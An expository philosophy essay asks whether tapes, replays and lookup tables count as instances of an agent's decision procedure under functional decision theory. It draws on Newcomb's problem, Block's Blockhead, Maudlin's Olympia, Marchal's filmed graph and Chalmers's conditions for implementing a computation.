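# Recordings, Replays and Lookup Tables as Instances of a Decision Procedure

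## The question, and the decision theory it arises in

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. In most decision theories, the agent weighs only the consequences of her own single act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and chooses as if she were fixing that output wherever it appears. If she has a twin who reasons exactly as she does, she also weighs the effects of the twin's choice, and she does the same for any prediction someone makes by modeling how she thinks.

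It is less clear whether something made from an agent's past outputs counts as an instance of her decision procedure. Suppose a machine taped the agent's last choice. She now faces the same choice again, and while she thinks it over, somebody plays the tape and moves money into or out of her account according to the recorded answer. The question is whether she is also deciding for the tape. Like the twin, it gives the same answer she gave, but it would give that answer to any question, and it doesn't weigh reasons as it plays. A written list of her answers to every question she might face raises the puzzle in a different form, because the list gives the right answer every time, yet whoever consults it only has to look that answer up.

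### Three theories and Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for theories of choice is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) discussed in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has since left, and the agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

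Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The probability of an outcome depends on which option the agent takes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists interpret that dependence as causal, not merely evidential. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the probability that it is full is p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. A predictor can follow the same reasoning, so agents who reason this way usually leave with $1,000. They would also disregard a tape made yesterday, because nothing they do today can change it.

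Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. If the agent learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% sure of the million, for an expected $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would expect a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So she takes one. Critics complain that EDT counts every correlation between an act and an outcome, even when the act has no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an honest blackmailer who can predict a householder and writes to her only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or the house has termites and she will refuse. A householder who follows EDT pays when she gets the letter, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, even though it has no effect on whether the house has them.

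An agent who follows FDT also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but her reasoning is closer to CDT. Like the causal theorist, she supposes a change and works out what would change with it, but she changes the output of her decision function rather than only the movement of her hand. If the function had output "one box", she would take one box, and the predictor, who modelled the function, would probably have filled the opaque box. If it had output "two boxes", the opaque box would probably be empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Unlike an EDT agent, she refuses to pay the blackmailer, because no output of her decision function would affect whether the house has termites.

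Yudkowsky and Soares give the three rules as formulas, which differ only in what stands after the bar:

```
EDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | ACT = a, OBS = x )
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

E(V | ...) is the expected value of the outcome on the supposition after the bar. The agent has observed x, her probabilities are P, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable by hand and recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, leaving the rest unchanged. In the FDT line, the agent sets the output of her decision function instead of her physical act, as she does in the CDT line. Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize this change in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not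 on your action." The observation x also becomes an input to the decision function, so an agent who sees something different sets a different variable.

None of this is settled. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking two (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why he thinks their account is wrong. A reader who agrees with him can still ask what FDT implies about recordings and lookup tables, since an absurd answer would be another reason to reject the theory.

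### What varies with the function

The relation that matters to an FDT agent is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems are computing the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They give the example of two well-functioning calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working on 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other will too. The calculators "may differ in design", and they need not exchange signals or share a history. One could even have been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. A fault, such as a cosmic ray upsetting one of the circuits, would weaken the connection, but the observer could still infer a good deal about either calculator from the other.

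Coincidence does not create this relation. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Levinstein and Soares make the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor bases her prediction on eye colour alone. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT takes both boxes in this version because the prediction, though it may usually be right, does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function.

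The central difficulty is that a decision function could not have given a different output on the same input, just as the sum 6288 + 1048 could not have come to anything else. An agent who supposes that it did is supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They find some encouragement in the fact that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions, but they offer no method for working out what else would have been different if the output had been. Their formula needs the graph G as an input, and they describe inferring such a graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms, to cover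 predictors who run only a rough approximation of the agent, and that no full account exists. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), a sympathetic restatement, still describes the definition of dependence as "somewhat fuzzy".

So the formula cannot settle the case of the tape. The answer depends on whether the graph contains an arrow from the function to the tape, and somebody has to decide that before applying the formula.

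*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, gives a shorter version of the rule, in which the agent chooses the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". This version leaves unclear what counts as an instance. A twin clearly does, but it is harder to say whether a tape of the twin does.

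### Function, procedure and run

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Yudkowsky and Soares use the terms "decision function", "decision procedure", "decision process" and "algorithm" more or less interchangeably. This does little harm when the examples are twins and calculators, but recordings and lookup tables require finer distinctions.

A decision function is the mathematical mapping from an agent's inputs (her beliefs, goals and observations) to her choices. It is a set of input-choice pairs and takes no time. A decision procedure is a step-by-step method for computing that function. A live run is a physical process that carries out the procedure on some input. An electronic calculator and a clerk with a pencil who both add 6288 and 1048 compute the same function by different procedures, in two separate runs. An instance here means a physical system that carries out the decision procedure,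 but people dispute what a system must do to qualify.

A recording is a stored trace of one live run. A replay plays that recording back, so it ends in the same output whatever the input is. A lookup table, also made from past outputs, stores an output for each possible input, so a user can find the output without computing it.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* contains a short computer program for Newcomb's problem. The program receives the agent's policy, which is itself a program, and calls it twice, once to fix the prediction and once to get the agent's decision. Changing the policy therefore changes both results together. The code for a game against an identical twin has the same structure. A programmer could add the tape to this code in two ways. She could write another call to the policy, in which case the tape's output would change whenever the policy does,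 or she could type in the answer that yesterday's call returned as a constant, in which case it would never change. Both are fair descriptions of the tape, since the constant describes what happens while it plays and the call describes how the answer got onto it.

### Two payments and five systems

A small example allows closer comparison. Someone offers an agent two payments, A and B, each worth 1, 2 or 3. She takes B if it pays more, and otherwise she takes A. Write (2,3) for the offer in which A pays 2 and B pays 3. There are nine possible offers, and the decision function is this:

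| | B pays 1 | B pays 2 | B pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 | A | B | B |
| A pays 2 | A | A | B |
| A pays 3 | A | A | A |

Now take five systems that might stand in for the agent.

The live comparer reads the two payments, subtracts A from B, and outputs B if the difference is positive and A otherwise. On (2,3), the difference is 1, so it outputs B.

The compiled table is a sheet of paper with nine lines. An engineer ran the live comparer once on each offer and wrote the output beside it. To use the sheet, a clerk finds the line for the current offer and reads off a letter, without subtracting anything. The table resembles, on a much smaller scale, Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

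The recording holds a trace of the comparer's run on (2,3): the two payments, the difference of 1, the check that it is positive, and the output B. Every replay passes through those states in that order and ends in B, even if the current offer is (3,1). The recording agrees with the function on three of the nine possible offers, because B is the right answer only for (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3).

The backed-up recording consists of the same tape, a working comparer and a switch. When the offer is (2,3), the tape plays and the comparer is idle. On any other offer, the switch stops the tape and starts the comparer. The arrangement therefore gives the same output as the function on all nine inputs, although on (2,3) the output comes from the tape alone, much as in Tim Maudlin's imaginary machine Olympia.

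The chance table also has nine lines, but no comparer was involved in making it. Somebody tossed a coin for each line, wrote A for heads and B for tails, and happened to get the right letter every time. The probability of that is 1 in 512. The table has the same letters in the same order as the compiled table.

All five systems output B on (2,3), so an observer who saw only that offer could not tell them apart by their outputs. Trying the other eight offers would distinguish the bare recording from the other four systems, but would not distinguish those four from each other. They differ only in what happens inside them and where their letters came from.

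For an agent who follows FDT, it can be expensive to get these differences wrong. Let the offer be (2,3), and let a bystander promise her a bonus of 10 if a system in the next room, one of the tapes or tables, outputs A on that offer. Which output of her function would be best? If the other system's output varies with the function, then A is worth 2 + 10 = 12 and B is worth 3. If it does not vary, the system outputs B regardless, and A is worth 2 against 3 for B. The ranking turns over on one arrow in the graph. (The simple comparer takes no account of the bonus and outputs B either way. The sums are for someone asking which output would have been best.)

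### Three questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a system computes a function, whether its output depends on that function, and whether the deliberating agent could be that system. The definition of subjunctive dependence encourages the confusion, because Yudkowsky and Soares introduce dependence with two systems that compute the same function. But their examples also include systems whose output depends on a function they need not compute. They write that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is not literally implementing the agent's decision function. She has an accurate representation of it, which might be only notes on scratch paper, and her prediction still depends on the function. They also allow for a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows and need not be able to add.

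Whether a system computes the function depends on how it works internally, so we have to decide whether finding a line on a sheet, or passing again through recorded states, is a way of working out which payment is larger. The backed-up recording adds a complication, since a comparer that never moves on (2,3) would have to make a difference to what the tape is doing on (2,3).

Dependence concerns the link between the system and the function. If the function had given A on (2,3), would the letter on the tape or the sheet have been different? The answer is not obviously the same for both tables, even though their contents are identical, because a comparer produced the letters in only one of them.

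The remaining question is which system the agent herself is. Levinstein and Soares describe functional decision theorists as thinking of agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, and an agent with an exact copy elsewhere may be unable to tell which of the two she is. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this when they discuss a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. Their agent, looking at a full box, reasons that the predictor is predicting her procedure and that her body is only "maybe" implementing it. This leaves open where her present thinking is happening. If the other system is a recording, she has to ask whether thinking like hers could occur in a replay, which will end in the recorded answer whatever offer is in front of her.

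## Lookup tables that give the agent's answer to every input

### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a much larger and better-known example than the nine-line sheet, a machine that keeps up an hour of typed conversation by looking up everything it types. Block meant it as a counterexample to a behaviourist view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

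Block explains how programmers could in principle write the machine's list. They start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is also finite. The programmers keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party makes sense throughout. They would probably find it easiest to give that party a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha. They then store the strings on tape.

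Suppose a visitor types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the visitor types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. In a variant, the programmers choose a single reply to each possible remark and arrange the conversations as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same opening share a path. The tree is closer to a decision function because it gives exactly one output for each history of inputs.

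The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but reasoned by different internal methods. His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence.

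Block credits the machine's good replies to its programmers. A critic might say the same of any machine that people build, and Block answers with the example of a pun. If his machine makes a clever one, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. If engineers had instead given a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own. He compares the table to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible remarks that somebody else thought up. Unlike the person speaking over the radio, who hears the question before answering, the programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

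In a note, however, Block adds that a machine of the same kind produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Authorship is therefore not what disqualifies the machine, and he would class the compiled table with the chance table. That seems right about what the clerk does, since she does the same thing with either sheet, but it may be wrong about what the letters depend on. Yudkowsky has argued that one should always ask where such a table came from.

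McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the toaster verdict itself. He begins with tables that people write. In his first case, an actor answers the visitor live as Aunt Bertha. In the next, a crowd of actors records a reply to every possible next remark just before it arrives. Further crowds work two remarks ahead, then three, and so on until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the visitor stops talking to the actors. He concludes that the finished table is a transmission line with a long delay and should not count as a contestant in its own right.

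But a table could be generated automatically. If a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, another program could unroll it into a table of everything it would type in an hour, much as an optimising compiler rewrites code without changing its results. McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program. He thinks we resist this because we look at the trivial search routine and ignore the table as a whole.

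The compiled table is a small version of McDermott's case, because it came from the live comparer. His argument assumes that the rewriting preserves everything that matters. It certainly preserves the outputs, and with only nine lines to examine, we can check what else it preserves.

### How large the table would be

Many people reply to Block that his table is too large to exist. Block himself suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Suppose that the visitor and the machine make ten remarks each, and that every remark is ten words long. The number of possible conversations is then

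```
850^(20 × 10)  =  850^200  ≈  7.65 × 10^585
```

Most of these are gibberish, but a full table must include replies to gibberish too. McDermott points out that the index can leave out the machine's replies, because the visitor's remarks determine them. That reduces the table to 850^100 lines, or about 8.7 × 10^292. By his figures, the observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is an extremely small unit used in physics), so the table would not fit even with one line in each of those cubes.

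Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates how long a conversation a lookup table could sustain. He takes speech to carry about 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A table the size of the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, could sustain about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the table could sustain about half a second more. Signals also need time to cross the table, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density could sustain less than 6 seconds.

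Block does not think such figures matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough for that. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whose reply McDermott reports, answer that Turing offered a test for the actual world rather than a definition, so a machine that could not actually be built does not count against it. Block also considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to amend the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block welcomes this as a concession, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system.

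In decision theory, we cannot dismiss a lookup table merely because it is too large. Nobody knows how to build Newcomb's predictor either, and a theory of choice still has to cover the case where an agent meets one. The size figures do help an agent work out what is actually in the next room. A system that has just talked with her sensibly for an hour is not a complete table of possible conversations, but one that has only ever dealt with nine offers could easily be a table on a sheet of paper.

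### What a full table keeps and what it loses

A full lookup table includes the agent's answer to every input it could have received. When the clerk is given (2,3), she reads off B. If the offer had been (3,1), she would have read off A, as the comparer would have done, whereas a replay of the run on (2,3) would still have ended in B.

The table does not preserve what the procedure would do if its intermediate values were different. On (2,3), the comparer computes a difference of 1. If a stray pulse turned that 1 into −1, the comparer would output A. Nothing on the sheet corresponds to this difference, so it cannot be altered there. The clerk's search does have an intermediate state, the line her finger rests on, and if somebody nudged her finger she might read the wrong letter. But no position of her finger represents how much more B pays than A. Faults also have different effects. If the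 comparer's final test jams at "positive", it outputs B on all nine offers, whereas an engineer who miswrites one letter on the sheet spoils one line.

A table loses less if it lists states instead of answers. Corbin (2008) describes such a table in *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, a mailing-list post about giant lookup tables. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Each entire grid is an address in the table, and the entire next grid is stored there. A similar table for the comparer would lead from "payments 2 and 3" to "difference 1", then to "positive", and then to B. If somebody reset the state to "difference −1", the next lookups would lead to "not positive" and then to A.

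A table of states can keep internal alternatives without doing any subtraction. Corbin scrambles the addresses so that nobody can say that the address already contains most of the calculation, and he still regards the result as an "unauthentic form of computation". In his table, no individual part of one state influences an individual part of the next, so a cell does not come on because its neighbours were on. One issue raised by David Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation is whether a system needs parts that interact in this way in order to compute.

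A table also fails to respond to changes in anything its index leaves out. The nine-line sheet is indexed only by payments. Suppose the agent's goals change and she now wants the smaller payment, so she takes B if it pays less and otherwise takes A.

| Offer | Letter on the sheet | Right answer under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A | A |
| (1,2) | B | A |
| (1,3) | B | A |
| (2,1) | A | B |
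| (2,2) | A | A |
| (2,3) | B | A |
| (3,1) | A | B |
| (3,2) | A | B |
| (3,3) | A | A |

The sheet is now right only where the payments are equal. An engineer can get all nine right answers from the live comparer with one change, by making it subtract B from A instead of A from B. She has to replace six letters on the sheet to get the same result.

She could have prepared for this by adding the goal to the index. The sheet would then have 18 lines, nine for each goal, and the clerk would look up the goal along with the payments. If ten yes-or-no facts about the agent's beliefs also affected her choice, the sheet would need 18 × 1,024 = 18,432 lines. Block's machine has the same weakness when a visitor asks about the latest news. He replies that the programmers could imitate someone who has been out of touch for years, or keep rewriting the tape.

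A larger index therefore lets the table's answers vary with goals and beliefs, but no index gives an answer table the comparer's difference of 1. The example also shows that "a table of the agent's answers to every input" is ambiguous. The nine-line sheet covers her decision function only for one fixed set of beliefs and goals.

### Whether the table computes the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of computing the same function. The clerk with the compiled table computes the same function as the comparer if a function is a set of input-output pairs and computing it means producing the right output for each input, but not if computing it means carrying out a procedure that works out which payment is larger.

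Yudkowsky and Soares say things that support both readings. They speak of a "fixed mathematical decision function", and mathematicians usually identify a function with its input-output pairs. When they defend Newcomb's problem as fair, they stress that the predictor responds to what the agent decides, not how she decides it. They also say that in their preferred version of FDT the agent chooses a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions, and a full table is a policy written out. But they also describe the decision function as "a collection of rules and methods" for selecting an action, and their agent cooperates with her twin because the two "follow the same course of reasoning", which a clerk looking up answers in a table does not do. Yudkowsky and Soares may not have meant to choose between the readings, since they say in a footnote that they take no position on what computations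 ultimately are.

If we read "function" as a set of pairs, the chance table also computes the function, because it has the same nine letters. The definition then makes the table's output depend on the agent's decision function, so if the chance table were in the next room, A would be the better output because of the bystander's bonus. That is hard to believe, since the coin for that line would still have come up tails if the comparer's rule had been different. The match between the table and the function is a coincidence, like the two pink calculators, and if the function's output had been different, the two would not have matched.

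On this reading, the verdict also depends on which inputs we include. The bare recording produces the wrong pairs across all nine offers, but if (2,3) is the only offer we include, it has exactly the right pairs, and so does a machine that can only print B.

If an instance has to follow the same procedure, neither table counts as one, and the coincidence causes no trouble. The difficulty now comes from the two calculators of different design, since one might add by carrying digits and the other by counting upwards. So the procedure cannot mean one exact series of steps. It has to include any method that works out the answer, and then we need to know how working out an answer differs from looking it up. A child who adds 6288 and 1048 on paper is clearly adding, even though she takes the sum of 8 and 8 from a table she has memorised.

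I would still read the definition as being about procedures, broadly understood, because otherwise a table that matched the function by luck would count as depending on it. But even if the engineer's compiled table doesn't count as computing the function, its entries may still depend on the function, just as a scribe's copy of a calculator's display depends on the calculation.

### Caches, partial tables and compression

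Many systems compute some answers and look up others. Suppose the comparer writes its answer on a card the first time it gets an offer, and reads the card whenever that offer comes up again. Programmers call such a store a cache. The comparer does a live run the first time it gets (2,3) and a lookup each time after that.

The difference becomes visible when the rule changes. Suppose the comparer has cards for (2,3) and (3,1), which read B and A. Its owner changes its rule from picking the larger payment to picking the smaller one, but forgets to throw the cards away. It now gives the right answer on seven offers and the wrong answer on the two with cards, because it wrote those cards under the old rule.

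A partial table has lines for some offers and leaves the rest to a live comparer. The backed-up recording is close to a partial table with a single line, except that it stores a whole trace rather than just a letter. If an engineer adds lines one at a time, the outputs never change, but the comparer handles fewer offers, and once all nine lines are in place it never runs. We can say that the arrangement carries out the procedure on the offers it sends to the comparer and looks up the rest, so we don't need to find a line at which the whole arrangement stopped computing the function.

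Compressed tables are harder to classify this way. For each value of A, an engineer could replace the three letters with the smallest payment at which B wins: 2 if A pays 1, 3 if A pays 2, and no payment if A pays 3. The clerk now looks up a threshold and compares B with it, so the procedure is part lookup and part comparison, with an intermediate state that somebody could alter. Compressing the table once more gives the agent's own rule, "B if B pays more". Compression shortens the sheet more when the range of payments is larger. If each payment could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the full sheet would have a million lines and the threshold version a thousand, while the rule would stay the same length.

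The same thing happens with conversations. McDermott imagines a visitor who gives his name and says that he will ask for it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every name he might give. A programmer would rather write one branch with a blank, store the name, and fill it in when the visitor asks. Block allows that such tricks might shrink his machine without making it smarter. McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." With enough of them, he argues, the programmer has stopped shortening a table and started writing a program that keeps track of a conversation.

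A 2026 dispute about consciousness raised the question of what a lookup table must be to stand in for a program. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a post by julianrdcosta, replies to a paper by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. According to the post, Hoel imagines replacing a language model with a lookup table that has the same inputs and outputs. A theory of consciousness based on internal workings will then make a different prediction for the table, even though the behaviour that testers rely on is the same. A theory based only on behaviour will make the same prediction for both, but no test could refute it.

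julianrdcosta objects that a table in the abstract has no behaviour to observe. Only a table on physical hardware has any, and for a language model nobody could build one. By his calculation, a fairly small model called Pythia-12b takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table of its outputs for every possible input would take 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. A reply from the paper's author, which appears with the post, denies that the substitute has to be buildable. If we could clearly define a machine that would refute general relativity, he says, its size would be no comfort to physicists. He adds that the table is only the extreme end of a chain of substitutes, some of which are much easier to construct.

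The distinction between an abstract table and a physical one is useful for decision theory, whoever is right about consciousness. An instance of the decision procedure is a physical system, so an abstract table, which is just the function's set of input-output pairs, cannot be one. Only the clerk together with the sheet the clerk holds could be an instance.

julianrdcosta also infers that anything which really does behave like a modern language model must have "nontrivial internal structure", because the bare table would not fit in the galaxy. That seems right, but it leaves open what the structure is. Read row by row, the nine letters are ABBAABAAA. An engineer could store them as run lengths: one A, two Bs, two As, one B, three As. To answer an offer, the clerk works out its place in the sequence and counts along the runs until she reaches it. She has a compressed table and several intermediate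 states, and at no point does she compare the two payments.

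## Recordings, Maudlin's Olympia and what counts as computing

A full lookup table contains the agent's answer to every offer but not the steps that led to it, while a recording includes those steps for only one offer. If computing only required passing through the right states in the right order, a replay of the comparer's run on (2,3) would be computing which payment is larger.

One way to avoid that result is to require that a computer also be able to pass through other states if its input had been different. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this requirement creates a problem for computational theories of consciousness. His main example is an imaginary machine that is essentially a replay with a lot of idle equipment attached.

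### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin asks how little a Turing machine can do while still running a given program. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write in the cell, which cell to move to and which state to enter next.

He starts with an ordinary clockwork machine called Klara, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He then rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them in order from left to right when it runs its program on one particular starting tape. Where the program returns to an earlier cell, he puts another trough further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together and count as a single cell. With a map of the changes, Klara carries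 out the same computation.

Once the troughs are in order, a much simpler device can do the same things to them. An armature carrying a hose travels along the row. It strikes a rod to open the drain of each trough Klara would have emptied, and the hose fills each trough she would have filled. A barrier keeps the water out of any other trough. When the armature reaches the end of the row, each trough is as full or empty as Klara would have left it. The armature has also passed through a series of distinct states, because each of its positions can stand for Klara's state at that step. Maudlin rules out trivial ways of distinguishing states, such as treating a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 as one state and its sitting there for the next minute as another.

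*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish 2016) describes this change as replacing a computation with a replay of its recording. The contents of the troughs don't affect the armature, which would have struck the same rods in the same order even if one trough had started full instead of empty. Maudlin concludes that if the armature computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input.

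He then adds machinery to restore what is missing. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the latch as it passes. On the expected tape, the float is already at the right height and stays still. On any other tape, some float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which pulls a wooden block out of the gears of a spare copy of Klara. That copy is already in the correct state for that step, so it takes over while another chain stops the armature. A run that visits N + 1 troughs needs N + 2 spare copies, one for each trough and one to continue after the armature reaches the end.

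The whole arrangement is called Olympia. By definition, Olympia is in a given state of the program when either a running copy of Klara is in that state or the armature is over the corresponding trough. Whatever the tape contains, Olympia does what Klara would have done, but on the expected tape the spare copies of Klara never move.

The backed-up recording has a similar design to Olympia's, with far fewer parts. Its switch checks the offer once, at the start, and a single comparer stands by. Suppose the offer is (2,3) and somebody changes the difference on the tape from 1 to −1 while it is playing. The tape still goes on to "positive" and B. In Olympia, by contrast, if somebody changes a trough before the armature reaches it, the float moves and a spare Klara continues with the changed value.

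The backed-up recording has the comparer's input alternatives, since it would respond correctly to any other offer. But it lacks the comparer's internal alternatives while the tape plays, since changing an intermediate state would not change the later ones. Olympia has both, and to make the recording match it, an engineer would need to add a sensor and a waiting comparer for each recorded step.

### Which premises conflict

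The theory under attack holds that a system is conscious because of the computation it performs. Maudlin takes its defenders to accept two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the toothache while it runs.
- **Necessity:** nothing has the toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.

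Maudlin adds the supervenience thesis that what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period. He thinks this is very hard for a materialist to avoid. If it is true, an inert object with no causal connection to that activity cannot create or remove an experience.

On the expected tape, Olympia runs the program, so by sufficiency it has the toothache. The spare copies of Klara stand still with their chains slack, so by supervenience removing the copies would not end the toothache. But that would leave only the armature, which computes at most a constant function, so by necessity there would be no toothache. At least one of the three claims must be false.

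The contradiction also depends on assuming that a system runs a program only if it would have followed the program on other tapes. Olympia and the bare armature make the same movements, but only Olympia meets this condition. If the bare armature also counted as running the program, there would be no contradiction, only the odd result that a hose moving along a row of troughs could feel pain.

Maudlin argues that a computational theory cannot give up sufficiency and would have little left without necessity, so he concentrates on defending supervenience. A critic might say that the physical processes in Olympia and in the bare armature differ simply because the two would have behaved differently in other circumstances. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If somebody removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path and a physicist would explain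 the path in the same way, but the removal changes where the ball would have gone after a different push.

He also makes the difference between the two machines very small. Suppose that somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each spare Klara, without touching them. If a float ever released the wooden block, the gears would catch on the metal and jam. Olympia can therefore no longer handle other tapes and no longer runs the program, although the metal doesn't affect any moving part on the expected tape. Rust could have the same effect by weakening the chains a little between runs, until they would snap if pulled. The computational theory implies that the toothache stops on the first run when the chains are that weak, even though nothing ever pulls them.

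These cases make it hard to believe that the metal could stop a toothache, but the metal does change whether Olympia runs the program, as the argument requires. Maudlin concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness, though it may be necessary. He adds that the alternatives that make up the program must be based in the machine's actual physical activity, as they are in a brain.

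### The filmed graph

Bruno Marchal had published a related argument in French in 1988, which Standish describes. In it, artificial neurons in a glass plate form a network and signal to one another with light. A camera films the network while it carries out a computation that is supposed to be conscious. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that each neuron still lights up when it would have before. He continues cutting connections until the film drives the whole network.

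Since the plate no longer contributes anything, Marchal removes it and keeps the film. The lamp then serves no purpose, so he switches it off. Only a strip of film moving through a projector remains. Motion is relative, so a stationary film with an observer moving past it should work equally well. If consciousness depended only on physical activity, the film would be conscious whenever somebody moved past it and unconscious when they stopped, which is absurd.

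Maudlin adds idle parts to a replay until it runs the program, whereas Marchal removes parts from a working machine until only a replay is left. Marchal's steps are harder to defend because the plate's neurons are still lighting up when he removes it, even if they no longer affect each other. Standish describes the plate as "basically inert" by then, but Maudlin's supervenience thesis covers only objects that do nothing, so it doesn't justify removing the neurons.

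A defender of the computational theory could also object much earlier. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which somebody cuts the connections in a brain and fits each neuron with a cartridge that stimulates it on schedule. Maudlin argues that the brain has stopped running its program, because neuron B would have fired even if its neighbour A had not. The same is true in Marchal's network as soon as the film replaces a connection.

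Standish has a different doubt. He argues that the film is not wholly independent of the original experience, because if the experience had been different, the film would have been different too. He concludes that the experience belongs to the original computation and that showing the film doesn't produce that experience again at a new time and place.

He also considers a way out of Maudlin's contradiction. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is taken literally, the inputs that do not occur here occur in other branches of the universe, and the spare Klaras move in some of those branches. This seems unlikely to satisfy anyone who accepts the supervenience thesis, because the Klaras beside this armature are still motionless and the thesis concerns causal connection to the activity that produces the experience.

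### Conditions for every state and every input

Maudlin relies on the idea that a program includes what the machine would do in other circumstances. Chalmers (1996) states this idea precisely in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, which replies to Hilary Putnam's argument that a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind.

A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, going through ABABABA over seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so Putnam can label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B". Under those labels, the rock also goes through ABABABA.

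Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched a single run of the automaton, not the automaton. For an automaton with inputs and outputs, he requires a mapping between physical and formal states that meets this condition:

```
For every rule (I, S) → (S′, O) of the automaton:
  if the system is in a state that maps to S
  and receives an input that maps to I,
  this causes it to enter a state that maps to S′
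  and to produce an output that maps to O.
```

Here, I is an input, S the current state, S′ the next state and O an output. The condition covers every rule, including those that a particular run never uses. It must also hold however the system reached its current state. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same states he did, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone through different ones.

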